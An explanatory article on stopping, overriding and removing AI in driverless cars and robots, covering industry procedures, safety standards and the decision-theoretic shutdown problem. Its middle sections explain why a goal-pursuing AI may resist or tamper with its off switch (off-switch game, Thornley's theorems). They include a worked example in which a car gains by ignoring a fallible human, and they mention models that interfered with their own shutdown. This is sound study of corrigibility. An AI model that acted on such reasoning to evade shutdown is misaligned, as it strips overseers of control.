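# Shutting down, overriding and removing AI systems in vehicles and robots

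## What it means to stop, override or remove an AI that runs a machine

Embodied AI systems sense and act through a physical machine, such as a car, an aircraft, a ship or a robot. Waymo and Tesla run taxis on American roads with nobody in the driver's seat, and engineers now control robot arms with models related to those behind chatbots. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, place the field at the overlap between industrial robots, many of which have little autonomy, and software agents, which are autonomous but mostly have no body. They concede that the name is partly marketing, meant to set recent work apart from traditional robotics.

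People near a machine run by an AI sometimes need to stop the machine, take control from the AI, or remove the AI. "Pulling the plug" can refer to any of these. The ambiguity does little harm with a laptop, but with a car it matters which one a person has done, because the car may still be rolling or under computer control, or may be blocking a junction.

### The AI and its machine

The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Order to Adopt* defines an automated driving system as the hardware and software that together can do the whole driving task on a sustained basis (levels 3 to 5 on the industry's scale of driving automation). A vehicle that carries this system is in autonomous mode when the system drives and in conventional mode when a person in the driver's seat does. The driving task includes steering, braking, watching the road and planning manoeuvres, but not choosing the destination.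 So a passenger who changes an automated taxi's destination has not taken over any of the driving.

The separation between the car and its driving system is easy to see in Waymo's Jaguar I-PACE, an electric car to which Waymo adds sensors and a computer. Waymo's *Emergency Response Guide and Law Enforcement Interaction Protocol* (2025) shows a second 12-volt battery in the rear trunk, isolated from the car's own, which powers components of the driving system.

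That taxi carries its driving computer with it. On-board control avoids network delay, but the machine has to power the computer. *VLA-ULAP* (Cao, Oi and colleagues, 2026) cites timings for one vision-language-action model, a type of model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. Each calculation took 76 milliseconds on a desktop graphics card rated at up to 450 watts, a heavy load for a robot's battery, and 458 milliseconds on a 130-watt module made for robots. At that slower speed, a robot that adjusts its movements 30 times a second would go through about 14 adjustments before it could respond to a change in the scene.

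When an AI controls a robot remotely, the model runs on a server that receives images from the robot and sends back movements. In *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (2026), a powerful server reached over Wi-Fi returned results up to about three times faster than the robot's own module, even including network delay, and one server could work for several robots. Switching off that server leaves all of those robots without instructions, but the AI keeps running for the others if only one robot is disconnected.

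Mixed arrangements divide the work between the robot and a remote server. Cao and colleagues put a small model on the robot, about a four-hundredth the size of the large one on the server, and called the large one only at scheduled moments. They tested this on a real arm, with 75 trials of putting a ping-pong ball in a bowl and 75 of putting a glue stick in a cup. Calls to the large model fell by 70 to 72 per cent, and the arm succeeded as often as before. *RoboECC* (2026) splits a single model between cloud and robot and adjusts the division as bandwidth changes. In *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization* (2026), if the cloud's plan arrives late, the on-board part carries on without waiting by combining the old plan with the current camera view.

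The mixed designs are meant to cope with slow or costly connections. As a side effect, cutting the connection may not stop the robot, or not immediately, unless its builders add a rule that it must stop when the link is lost. Tesla has such a rule. According to its *First Responder Interaction Plan* (2025), a Robotaxi with connectivity trouble flashes its hazard lights rapidly and tries to pull over at the nearest safe place.

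### Three interventions on one taxi

Shutdown ends the AI system's operation, whether or not anyone cuts the machine's power. Override is a human command or control input that takes precedence over the AI system while the system stays in the machine. Removal means detaching the AI system's hardware or deleting or replacing its software.

If a police officer opens a door of a Waymo taxi standing at the kerb in autonomous mode, the car will not drive itself. The other three conditions that prevent it from driving itself are a deployed airbag, the gear selector in Park and an applied parking brake. Opening the door is an override because it takes precedence over whatever route the software had planned, but it is a limited one, since it holds the car still without letting the officer steer. It neither removes the AI nor shuts it down, so Waymo tells crews to keep a door open until they have turned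 the car off or cut its 12-volt supply.

She now presses the start-stop button, but it does not work in autonomous mode. She cannot move the gear selector or the parking brake by hand either. The "disengage" buttons on the steering wheel start a call to Waymo's staff, who may ask her to verify her identity before they authorise manual mode. Once they do, the AI has stopped driving, but the car still has power, and the computer is still on board and may well still be running. If the officer then walks away without touching the wheel, the AI's driving has been shut down without the AI being removed or a human taking over.

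After an override, the AI can resume when the command lapses, whereas somebody has to start it again after a shutdown. Without this distinction, every deliberate shutdown could count as a kind of override, because the staff's authorisation is also a human command that takes precedence. Tesla's dashboard shows nearly the same distinction. A grey steering-wheel icon means that autonomous mode is off but available. If there is no icon, the mode is off and will stay off until a Tesla representative has reviewed the incident and restarted it.

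An AI driving system can shut down without any human involvement. According to a California State Assembly document, a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign in October 2021. Federal investigators found that the driving system had shut down after a rare combination of small rounding errors, and that the car kept moving and crashed within 2.5 seconds.

A technician can remove an AI without shutting it down or overriding it, for example by unbolting the added computer from a taxi that has been switched off for a week. The AI is not running, so there is nothing to shut down and no command to override. If the technician replaces the software instead, a different AI will drive the car the next morning. If a robot's AI runs on a server, a technician can delete the robot's connection software while the AI continues to run on the server.

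Cutting a vehicle's power does not clearly count as stopping, overriding or removing its AI. Waymo's car needs its 12-volt supply to shift into Park or apply the parking brake, so a crew that cuts the cables first can do neither. Waymo advises using wheel chocks in any case. On a Tesla, cutting the low-voltage battery's cables does not necessarily disable the low-voltage system. Crews must also cut a dedicated loop of wire and wait two minutes, and even then the high-voltage battery stays live.

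### Who can intervene, and with what

To intervene, a person needs access to the machine or its controls, a control that works, the authority to use it, and enough time. The legal scholar Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, has a slightly different list: what people can interrupt, who may do so, what evidence justifies it and whose knowledge counts. An accident he recounts shows why knowledge belongs on the list. In February 2026 a man fell at the foot of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his shirt tightened round his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and he died ten days later. The riders had access to a marked stop button, permission to press it and enough time, but none of them pressed it.

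A **passenger** in a driverless taxi sits closest to the controls but has the least formal standing. The California DMV defines a passenger as an occupant with no role in operating the vehicle, who may summon it and enter a destination. But a passenger can stop a Tesla Robotaxi by unbuckling the seat belt, which makes the car disengage autonomous mode and park. Few people would think to unbuckle in a moving car during an emergency.

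A **bystander** can reach only the outside of the car and make a phone call. A taxi has no equivalent of the red stop button on an escalator, which anyone present may press without asking. An open door provides a limited override, but a bystander can't use it if the door is locked.

**Police officers and firefighters** have legal authority, but they usually need a company to give them access to the controls. Section 38751 of California's Vehicle Code, reproduced by FindLaw, took effect on 1 July 2026. If a driverless car has an override system that lets someone on the spot move it, the manufacturer must give police and firefighters access to that system in an emergency and train them to use it. At Tesla, a uniformed officer holds a badge up to a camera on the car's door pillar, and a representative then grants access to the controls. Waymo says it has trained more than 35,000 first responders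 in person.

The *Order to Adopt* separates two jobs for remote staff. A remote assistant gives the vehicle information, advice or revised goals, or alerts it to the need to fall back to a minimal risk condition (a stable stop). A remote driver steers, brakes or accelerates in real time. Waymo describes its staff as assistants in the Czech news report *Samořídící auta porušují zákony a blokují záchranáře* (Centrum.cz), saying they supply context and suggestions while the on-board system keeps control. This advice is weaker than an override, since the AI still decides what to do with it. Tesla's staff can also drive the car remotely, but only as a last resort, as Moon (2026) reported in *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*.

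California's code requires a remote operator, whatever their usual role, to answer officials within 30 seconds and be able to immobilise the car, move it as directed or let an official move it. A car travelling at 30 miles an hour covers about 400 metres in 30 seconds.

The **manufacturer** can act on the whole fleet and is in the best position to replace software or remove hardware. California gives manufacturers two minutes after an official's emergency message to direct their cars away from an area. Some problems need a person at the car, and Waymo sends roadside crews for these. Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026) describes a law that will require companies, from July 2028, to send local technicians who can manually move or tow a stranded car.

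A **regulator** has great authority over operators but no control inside the car. California's DMV revoked Pony.ai's permit after the 2021 crash, and its counterpart in Texas can restrict, suspend or withdraw an operator's authorisation. Such an order can keep a fleet off the road for months, but it can't stop a car in time to protect a pedestrian in front of it.

### Two opposed intuitions

A body can make an AI easier to stop because it is in one place and needs energy. Perez worries that when software agents spread over many computers, "a stop at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere", whereas a vehicle can be physically blocked. Tesla tells crews who cannot reach its staff to "cage" the vehicle by blocking it in front, behind and at the sides. Moon reported that Waymo cars without charge had ended up stranded. Both advantages have limits. A Robotaxi whose battery runs low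 drives itself to a charging station, and an AI that controls a body remotely is somewhere else.

Intuitively, though, a body makes an AI harder to stop, because the machine moves, exerts force and may carry people who depend on it. Perlo and colleagues argue that embodied systems can cause immediate physical damage more easily than purely virtual ones. Stopping a machine can also do damage. Perez notes that even an escalator can injure its riders if someone stops it without cause. The problem is worse in a driverless car, because the system someone wants to switch off may be the only thing able to pull the car over.

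In Perez's study, two language models coded about 1,400 incidents of AI harm under a protocol fixed in advance. Nobody had stopped the system in roughly 80 per cent of the 1,213 incidents he kept. Where a stop had been possible, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and societal harms, but for physical harms it was mostly the technical capacity to stop. This gives the second intuition only some support, because the same technical gap appeared with agentic systems, many of which have no body.

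The two intuitions also partly reflect different goals. A person who wants the AI to stop acting can point to the chocks and the empty battery, but keeping everybody in and around the car safe afterwards depends on where the car comes to rest and who is inside. The European Union's AI Act calls for both, through a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings a high-risk system to a halt "in a safe state". Perez complains that such rules rarely specify what a safe state is.

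## What decision theory says about switching off a machine with a body

A stop button works only if the machine does not disable it. Decision theorists study how an agent with given beliefs and preferences would choose, and some have asked whether an AI pursuing a goal would have any reason to let people switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) traces this worry to a 1951 radio talk in which Alan Turing spoke of "turning off the power at strategic moments". It credits Stephen Omohundro (2008) with the argument that switching a machine off could be difficult. A machine is more likely to reach its goal, whatever that is, if it is still running, so it has a reason to avoid shutdown even if nobody gave it a wish to survive. In this literature, "prefer" and "want" describe a pattern of choices and do not imply feelings.

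### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reduced the problem to one decision by a robot and one by a human. The robot has an action in mind whose value to the human, U, it does not know for certain. Its only aim is to do what is best for her. It moves first and has three options:

- It can act at once and bypass the human, which yields U.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
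- It can announce the action and wait. The human then either lets it go ahead, which yields U, or switches it off, which yields 0.

The human can tell whether the action is good for her, even though she could not have written out all her preferences in advance. Suppose she never errs, so she stops the robot exactly when U is negative. If the robot waits for her decision, it gets the full value of a good action and 0 from a bad one. If it acts at once, it also carries out the bad actions, and if it switches itself off, it loses the value of the good ones. Waiting is therefore never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be positive or negative, because the robot learns from her choice which it is.

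The argument fails if the stop carries no information. If lightning determined whether the robot went off, waiting would yield a random mixture of U and 0, and the robot could do at least as well by choosing the better option itself. The argument also fails if the robot is already certain of U, because it then has nothing to learn from the human, and any chance that she will make a mistake is a reason to bypass her. The paper's example is a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch, because the car has little doubt about what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of driving.

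Most people fall somewhere between the toddler and the perfect judge. If the robot's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting is

σ² × (how closely her permission tracks U) − |μ| × (the chance that she reverses the robot's best guess).

A robot has more reason to wait for a human's decision when it is uncertain what the human wants, and less when it has a strong opinion about the action. The better the human's judgement, the more that uncertainty favours waiting. Designers cannot just make the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot that knows too little about what people want is of little use to them.

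A robot facing a fallible human will keep its off switch only if it represents its own uncertainty, a result first published in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025). *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) simulated 1,000 robots that each learned a person's preferences from 30 imperfect choices. When the robot held only a single best estimate of those preferences, deferring to the person was never its best option. This matters for how engineers build these systems, because an ordinary neural network holds only such an estimate.

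A robot that is uncertain about human values can still resist being switched off. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) presents scenarios in which a programmer's error in the robot's model of human values removes its incentive to obey. Benavoli and colleagues concede an objection by Garber and colleagues that the guarantee weakens when human and machine hold different beliefs about the state of the world. Such differences are normal around a vehicle, because a person on the pavement sees different things from those the car's sensors detect. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their robot can learn about U only from the human. If it had another source of information, it might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide.

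### When stopping has a cost

The game gives switching off a value of 0. That is about right for a laptop, but stopping a moving machine can itself cause harm. The following example uses invented numbers to show what difference this makes.

Suppose a driverless car can take an action worth +10 to its passenger with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If stopping has a value of 0, waiting for the decision of a human who never errs is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. If the human stops every bad action but also one good action in ten, waiting is worth 0.8 × 0.9 × 10 = 7.2. The car should wait in both cases.

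Now suppose every stop causes a loss of 15, as it might at high speed. A human who never errs still stops the bad action, because a loss of 15 is better than a loss of 20, and waiting is worth 8 − 0.2 × 15 = 5. A human who wrongly stops one good action in ten stops 28 actions in every hundred, 20 bad and 8 good. Waiting is then worth 7.2 − 0.28 × 15 = 3, which is less than the 4 from acting at once, so the car serves its passenger better by ignoring this human.

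| The car's choice | Stopping costs nothing | Stopping costs 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 4 | 4 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | −15 |
| Wait for a human who never errs | 8 | 5 |
| Wait for a human who stops one good action in ten | 7.2 | 3 |

If the human never errs, waiting is better than acting as long as stopping does less harm than the bad action, whose harm is 20. The more harm stopping does, the less human error it takes to make acting the better choice. When stopping does no harm, waiting is better until the human wrongly stops half of all good actions. When the harm of stopping is 15, the limit is one in twenty.

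The example optimistically assumes that the human considers the loss caused by stopping. If she judged only the action, she would stop one worth −10 and end up with −15. The example also leaves out time. Waiting for an answer doesn't reduce the payoff in the game, but a car may still be moving while it waits.

### Corrigibility and safe interruptibility

Work on the off-switch game tries to make obedience follow from the machine's goal of helping, whereas earlier work tried to build obedience in directly. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it, even though a rational agent would by default have reasons to resist. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, lists their four requirements. The system should tolerate or assist attempts to alter it or turn it off, and it should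 not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should tend to repair safety measures that break, and it should preserve the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes. A corrigible robot would thus tend to get a jammed emergency stop repaired, rather than merely allow the repair.

The analysis assumes an agent that maximises expected utility and can affect its own shutdown button. Such an agent has an incentive to keep people from pressing the button if it expects more utility from running, and to get the button pressed if it expects more from stopping. One remedy is to give the agent a compensating reward on shutdown, so that it expects the same utility either way. But an agent that gains nothing from blocking the button also gains nothing from protecting it, so it has no reason to maintain a part that matters only during shutdown. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described the best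 outcome of this approach as a robot indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. Soares and colleagues concluded that no proposal had met all their requirements and left the problem "wide-open".

Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong's work on safe interruptibility (2016) studies the narrower problem of how interruptions affect a machine that learns by trial and error. If people keep stopping a warehouse robot near a loading bay, the robot may learn that it gets little reward there, or that it gets more when nobody can reach the button. Perez summarises the finding as showing that a learner can learn to avoid interruptions or to seek them, and that only some algorithms can prevent both.

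Orseau and Armstrong model an interruption as temporarily forcing the agent to behave differently. "Off-policy" algorithms can learn about the best behaviour while following another. If there are limits on how often interruptions occur, these algorithms still learn what they would have learned without them. The result therefore requires a suitable algorithm, limited interruptions and a machine that is still learning, so it does not apply to a car whose software stays fixed while it drives. It also does not establish that a machine following the best policy for its given reward will leave the switch alone, which is the question the off-switch game addresses.

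### Thornley's theorems

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, asked how general the difficulty is. He wanted an agent that shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button, does not try to cause or prevent the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. His three theorems rest on conditions that look harmless individually.

| Condition | What it requires of the agent | Used in theorem |
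|---|---|---|
| Option Set Independence | Its preference between two prospects stays the same whatever else is on offer | 1, 2, 3 |
| Transitivity | If it ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C | 1, 2, 3 |
| Completeness | It can compare any two prospects, if only to rank them equal | 2, 3 |
| Backward Induction | It predicts its next choice and takes that into account now | 1 |
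| Better Chances | It prefers a higher probability of whatever it prefers | 1 |
| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | It does not care whether it tampered with the button, only about the rest of what happens | 1 |
| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | Moving probability between prospects that it ranks equal makes no difference to it | 1 |
| Pareto Indifference | It ranks two histories equal if they match in utility at every step and in the time of shutdown | 3 |

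The first theorem concerns an agent that can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. These choices differ only in how likely they make a press. Thornley proves that the agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers the outcome without one, and try to cause a press if it prefers the outcome with one. This is because tampering makes the preferred outcome more likely and, under the theorem's conditions, has no downside for the agent.

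An agent with no preference about the button would avoid this problem, but the second theorem makes such agents seem rare. Thornley imagines an AI that discovers facts and prefers more of them to fewer. It can discover zero to five facts in either a short run before shutdown or a long run, which gives 36 possible pairs of one short and one long run. Under the theorem's conditions, it can lack a preference in at most six pairs. In the other thirty or more, it prefers one length of run to the other, so it often has a reason to influence the button.

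Tampering usually takes time and energy, but the third theorem shows that a patient agent may do it anyway. If the AI would rather discover 101 facts at the next step than 50 now, it would also give up those 50 facts to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from discovering the 101. A more patient agent would give up more, and an agent with no patience would be nearly useless.

The theorems do not depend on why the agent prefers to keep running. A car's AI could have a good reason. If pressing the shutdown button at speed would leave nobody in control, a system that gave weight to its passengers' safety would prefer that nobody pressed it. Under Thornley's conditions, it would then try to prevent the press, just as a system concerned only with finishing its route would.

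Thornley uses the conditions as a checklist, since an agent that reliably leaves its shutdown button alone must violate at least one of them. He found no condition that engineers could clearly train an agent to violate while keeping it both safe and useful. The obvious approach is to train the agent to be averse to tampering with the button, but it might learn to avoid only the particular tricks its trainers punished, or it might tamper anyway when the stakes were higher.

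He has since explored dropping Completeness, so that the agent has no preference between runs of different lengths. Thorstad describes experiments by Cullen and colleagues (2026), who trained agents of this kind to collect coins on small grids. The agents collected nearly as many coins as possible for each length of run, while choosing almost at random between lengths. Thorstad objects that a longer run is often worth having, and such an agent will reject it half the time, however many coins it offers. A taxi that was indifferent between ending a run halfway and ending it at the destination would have a serious defect.

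### Shutdown in specified circumstances

In a June 2026 paper, Thorstad questions the demand that an agent should always shut down on request. He asks only that it shut down when asked "in circumstances C", that it not try to prevent requests in those circumstances, and that it otherwise pursue its goals competently. He is concerned with circumstances in which the agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. He argues that Thornley's theorems do not show this weaker aim to be difficult.

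Thorstad argues that an agent can prefer one thing in general and another once asked. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an AI that prefers to keep running may take an urgent request to stop as evidence that running would be disastrous, as in the off-switch game. If it cares about human wishes, it will also distinguish between tampering after a request and tampering without one, which violates one of Thornley's conditions. Thornley's defenders can reply that a badly built agent may misread the request or not care about it. Thorstad accepts that this would restore the difficulty, but says they still have to argue for it.

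An ordinary car journey does not threaten humanity, so it falls outside the circumstances Thorstad has in mind. His formula can still be applied to it, and a moving vehicle is a good test. There is little reason to refuse a shutdown when the car is parked at the kerb. On a motorway with nobody at the wheel, an immediate shutdown could cause the crash that the person requesting it feared. But that person may be right that something is wrong, and simply driving on would defeat the purpose of the request. Being in motion is therefore seldom a reason to refuse, and the car should usually delay the shutdown only until it reaches a safe state.

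If the car is heading for a pedestrian whom its sensors have missed, even a short delay is too long. An override can brake the car immediately without shutting down the AI. The description "in motion" does not distinguish this case from the motorway case.

If the AI decides whether the circumstances hold, the fault that led someone to press the button may also corrupt its judgement. Suppose the car in the worked example estimates the loss from a stop at 15 when it is really 2. With a human who wrongly stops one good action in ten, waiting is really worth 6.6, but the car calculates 3 and acts at once for 4. Much as in Carey's scenarios, acting at once is reasonable given the car's estimate, but it bypasses a useful safeguard. A safer design would tie the condition to something outside the AI's judgement, such as a separate speed sensor. Waymo's start-stop button follows a fixed rule of this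 sort, because it is disabled in autonomous mode. The rule does not depend on whether the car is moving, so the button is disabled even when the car is stopped at the kerb.

Thorstad also drops Thornley's ban on agents causing their own shutdown, because an agent on course for catastrophe might do well to encourage being shut down. The ban is worth keeping for vehicles, because an AI that caused its own shutdown in the fast lane would be as dangerous as one that resisted it.

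### Absolute priority for the stop command

Benavoli and colleagues take the opposite approach and put the stop command above everything else. They first consider giving the robot a large bonus for obeying. The bonus would have to exceed anything the robot could gain by disobeying, but a robot can take on any number of tasks, so no finite bonus is always large enough. An infinite bonus also fails, because every obedient option then has infinite value and the robot cannot choose among them.

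Their solution ranks the robot's options in two stages. The robot first compares them by whether they comply with the shutdown instruction, and it considers the task only to break ties. After a stop command, no amount of task value can justify staying on. The ranking also rules out the robot switching itself off without a command, which a moving vehicle needs. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) contains a similar ranking that also puts keeping the switch accessible ahead of the task, which matters for a robot that could physically block its own switch.

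The construction assumes that the value of shutting down does not depend on what the robot is doing, and Benavoli and colleagues compare the command to an emergency stop. The assumption is doubtful for a car, where the harm of an abrupt stop depends on the manoeuvre in progress. They respond that switching off an aircraft's autopilot is acceptable because a qualified pilot is there to take over, and that where there is no such person, the system must go into a fail-safe state. They say designers need only ensure that "the surrounding infrastructure can handle the resulting transition to a safe state".

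Giving a shutdown command absolute priority is sensible where a vehicle's surroundings allow it to stop safely, but dangerous where they don't. In the worked example, a car that always obeys the command gets a value of 3 when it could have had 4. If a backup controller and a clear hard shoulder reduce the loss caused by stopping from 15 to 5, waiting has a value of 5.8, and obedience no longer conflicts with the passenger's interest. With the same human error, the conflict disappears whenever that loss is below about 11.4.

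The rule also gives great power to whoever issues the command. Perez describes a software agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator's privileges because a stranger changed his display name to match the owner's. A taxi that obeyed absolutely would need a good way to tell a police officer from a prankster. Benavoli and colleagues also leave open how to implement their ranking in a real AI system, and show that a robot would have difficulty learning it from examples of human preferences.

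### Which results depend on a body

None of the proofs requires the machine to have a body. Benavoli and colleagues illustrate their framework with a shop assistant deciding on refunds, and Thornley worries about digital agents that copy themselves to new servers as well as about robots. The incentive to disable a switch, the value of uncertainty and the trade-off with patience are the same for a chatbot as for a car. The tests in which language models have interfered with their own shutdown also involved no physical machine.

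The body matters mainly because it affects how much harm stopping the machine can do, which the off-switch game sets at zero. Stopping software can also do harm, for instance when someone halts a payment system halfway through a transfer. In a vehicle, however, the harm can change from one second to the next with speed and traffic, and people may be injured. The harm also depends on the type of intervention. The mathematics of the game requires only a person who can veto an action, so it applies to an override as well as a shutdown. An override that leaves the AI steering may do far less harm than a shutdown.

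A body also makes resistance harder to recognise. Perez contrasts a train, which resists stopping only through momentum, with a capable AI agent, which can work out how people plan to stop it and act against them. A driverless vehicle could resist in both ways. If a car keeps moving after a stop command, an observer cannot tell at first whether it is looking for a safe place to stop or ignoring the command.

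## Stopping or overriding a machine that is already moving

A car that is still moving after a stop command may be braking as hard as it can. At 30 metres per second (108 kilometres an hour), a car whose brakes respond half a second after the command covers 15 metres before it begins to slow. If it then loses 6 metres per second of speed every second, it takes another 5 seconds to stop. The total distance is

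speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration) = 30 × 0.5 + 30² ÷ (2 × 6) = 15 + 75 = 90 metres.

The car would hit a person standing 60 metres ahead at about 19 metres per second, even though it had obeyed the command. Each extra second of delay, for instance while a remote operator studies the camera image, adds 30 metres to the stopping distance. Halving the car's initial speed cuts the total stopping distance to about 26 metres, because braking distance depends on the square of the speed.

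Perez makes a similar point about trains. Physics determines how long a train takes to stop, so regulators can only change the conditions, by setting speed limits, minimum gaps between trains or brake standards. Lowering a driverless vehicle's speed may likewise do more to make it stoppable than improving its stop button.

### The three stop categories

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, divides stops into three categories based on what happens to the power supply of the actuators, which are the motors and other parts that make the machine move.

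| Category | What happens | Allowed as an emergency stop |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The actuators lose power at once, and the machine comes to rest without control | Yes |
| 1 | The machine uses its power to stop under control, and then loses it | Yes |
| 2 | The machine stops under control and keeps its power | No |

Schneider Electric, which makes industrial equipment, calls category 0 an "uncontrolled stop". The sensor maker wenglor's *Stop Category* says engineers may use category 2 for a change of operating mode, but not when someone is in danger. According to the blog post *Stop Categories*, ISO 13850, the standard for emergency stops, sets the same limit. Category 2 leaves the motor powered, so a fault or a stray command can restart it while somebody's arm is still in the machine. For an ordinary stop, the post recommends category 2 where a machine needs power to stay safe.

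The passages Perez quotes from ISO 13850 also require that a "single human action" start the emergency stop and that the stop override all other functions. A Waymo taxi has no emergency stop of this kind.

All three categories concern power to the actuators, and the computer may have a separate supply. After an emergency stop, an AI that controls a robot can therefore keep receiving camera images and sending movement commands that no motor carries out. The emergency stop overrides the AI without shutting it down, and the AI can move the robot again as soon as somebody resets the button and restores power.

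### An arm, a car and an aircraft

A robot arm is the easiest of these machines to stop because it stands on a fixed base. An immediate power cut works well if the arm has brakes that clamp its joints when the power goes off. *Stop Categories* warns that without such brakes, a vertical axis may drop along with whatever it carries. A fast, heavy arm has a lot of momentum, so a controlled stop followed by a power cut may bring it to rest sooner and in a more predictable place.

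IEC 60204-1 covers industrial machines, so its categories apply to cars and aircraft only by analogy. A moving car coasts if its motor loses power, and if the same cut disables electric steering and brakes, a driverless car coasts with nothing in control of it. The equivalent of category 1 is much safer because the car steers to a suitable place, brakes and applies its parking brake before losing power. Waymo's Jaguar needs its 12-volt supply to apply the parking brake, so the order matters even at a standstill. Heavy lorries have spring brakes, which air pressure holds off and which clamp the wheels when the pressure fails. These are only a partial remedy, because nobody is steering the lorry while it brakes.

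An aircraft can stop safely only by landing, which may be an hour away. A small drone with four rotors falls if its motors stop. An airliner can glide without its engines, but it still needs working controls and somewhere to land. Another pilot, human or automatic, therefore has to be ready to take over before anyone shuts down the system flying the aircraft.

Pilots can also stop a manoeuvre without stopping the aircraft. If an approach to the runway becomes unstable, the crew is supposed to abandon it, climb away and try again. Perez cites a Flight Safety Foundation project which found that only about 3 per cent of unstable approaches end this way. These crews have the training, authority and working controls to abandon the approach, and are required to do so. A clear stop procedure therefore does not ensure that people will stop in time.

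### Robots that fall when the power goes

A two-legged robot stays upright because its motors constantly correct its balance. If the motors lose power and the joints go slack, it crumples. If brakes lock the joints, it may topple like a post. The top of a uniform post 1.6 metres tall hits the ground at about 7 metres per second, or 25 kilometres an hour. Cutting the power immediately could therefore injure the person who pressed the button if they are standing next to the robot.

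Keeping the robot standing under power avoids the fall, but this is a category 2 stop, which the standards rule out for emergencies. The remaining option is for the robot to crouch or sit down before losing power. This takes time and floor space, and it needs a working balance controller, which may be the part that has failed.

The opinion piece *AI robots can go rogue* (Barez, 2026) calls for safety layers that "don't depend on the AI being right", including a physical emergency brake. On a wheeled robot, this could be a relay and a set of brakes. On a legged robot, the emergency system also has to get the machine to the ground without hurting anyone. Whether it can do so depends largely on how the builders have divided the software. If the AI only chooses tasks and a separate conventional controller keeps the robot balanced, a stop can cut off the AI and let the controller lower the robot.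 If one learned model does both, cutting it off also disables balance control.

Perez's account of software agents supports this division. A model's output has no effect until an ordinary program executes it, and people can stop that program whatever the model produces. A robot's motor controller has the same role and can ignore the AI's commands once someone presses the stop button.

Existing safety standards do not fully cover robots that must actively balance to stay upright. IEEE (2025), the engineers' association, found that most robot standards assume the robot is fixed in place or stable when it stands still. According to a proposal for a new standard published by BSI, the British standards body, ISO 3691-4 covers driverless industrial trucks but excludes machines that balance actively, ISO 10218 covers industrial robots but not the risks of their moving about, and ISO 13482 does not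 cover robots in industrial settings.

The new standard, ISO 25785-1, covers industrial robots that need active control to keep their balance and, as ISO puts it, "could become unstable in the absence of power". They include two-legged, four-legged and self-balancing wheeled robots. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, from Novanta, a company in the working group, dates the start of the work to July 2025 and gives a three-year timeline, which would put completion in mid-2028. In June 2026 ISO listed the document as a committee draft under consultation, so its requirements could still change. DIN, the German standards body, lists a parallel project, begun in January 2026, to adopt it as a European standard.

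Even when finished, the standard will apply only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access. It will not cover humanoid robots in homes, in hospitals or on streets, where bystanders are less likely to know that switching a robot off may make it fall.

### Minimal risk condition and safe state

A driverless car's nearest equivalent of crouching before a power cut is reaching a minimal risk condition. In the SAE J3016 standard, this is a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when the car cannot or should not continue its journey. The automated driving system has to bring the car to this condition without human help. Pony.ai's test car did not reach it before crashing in 2021. The car crashed at most 2.5 seconds after the shutdown, less than half the time the car in the braking calculation needs to stop.

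"Minimal" means the lowest risk the car can reach in its circumstances, which may still be high. A car with working sensors and steering can look for a lay-by. If the sensors on one side have failed, changing lanes may be more dangerous than stopping in the current lane. A car that stops in its lane with its hazard lights on has reached a minimal risk condition, but another car may still run into it.

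The definition covers the risk of a crash but not whether the vehicle blocks others. A taxi standing across the exit of a fire station is stable and stopped, but the fire engine cannot leave. Driverless taxis have blocked streets in this way. A stop command doesn't help because the car has already stopped, so someone has to restart the driving system, drive the car by hand or remotely, or tow it away.

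Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers the people who oversee high-risk systems, requires that a system can be halted "in a safe state", but the Act does not settle whether a halt that blocks a road counts as safe. Perez objects that the Act makes the provider build this capability and the deployer arrange the oversight, but does not specify who may order a halt, on what evidence, or what happens if the halt fails. Most governments have not gone as far. Only seven of the forty AI governance instruments Perez surveyed contained binding requirements about stopping.

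These duties do not apply yet. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The National Law Review gives both new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will not apply directly to most vehicles. Under Article 2, AI in cars, aircraft, ships and trains stays under the EU's existing vehicle safety laws, and the European Commission only has to take the AI Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws. The Act therefore leaves open whether a driverless car must have a stop control, who may use it, and whether a car stopped in a traffic lane is in a safe state.

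### Perez's four kinds of interruption

Perez describes four kinds of stop, each with a typical machine. Real cases can combine several of them.

| Kind and example | What makes stopping difficult | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Simple: an escalator | Somebody has to notice the danger and press the button | Anyone present |
| Sequenced: a chemical plant | An abrupt halt can release heat, pressure or toxic gas | Trained operators, or regulators and courts |
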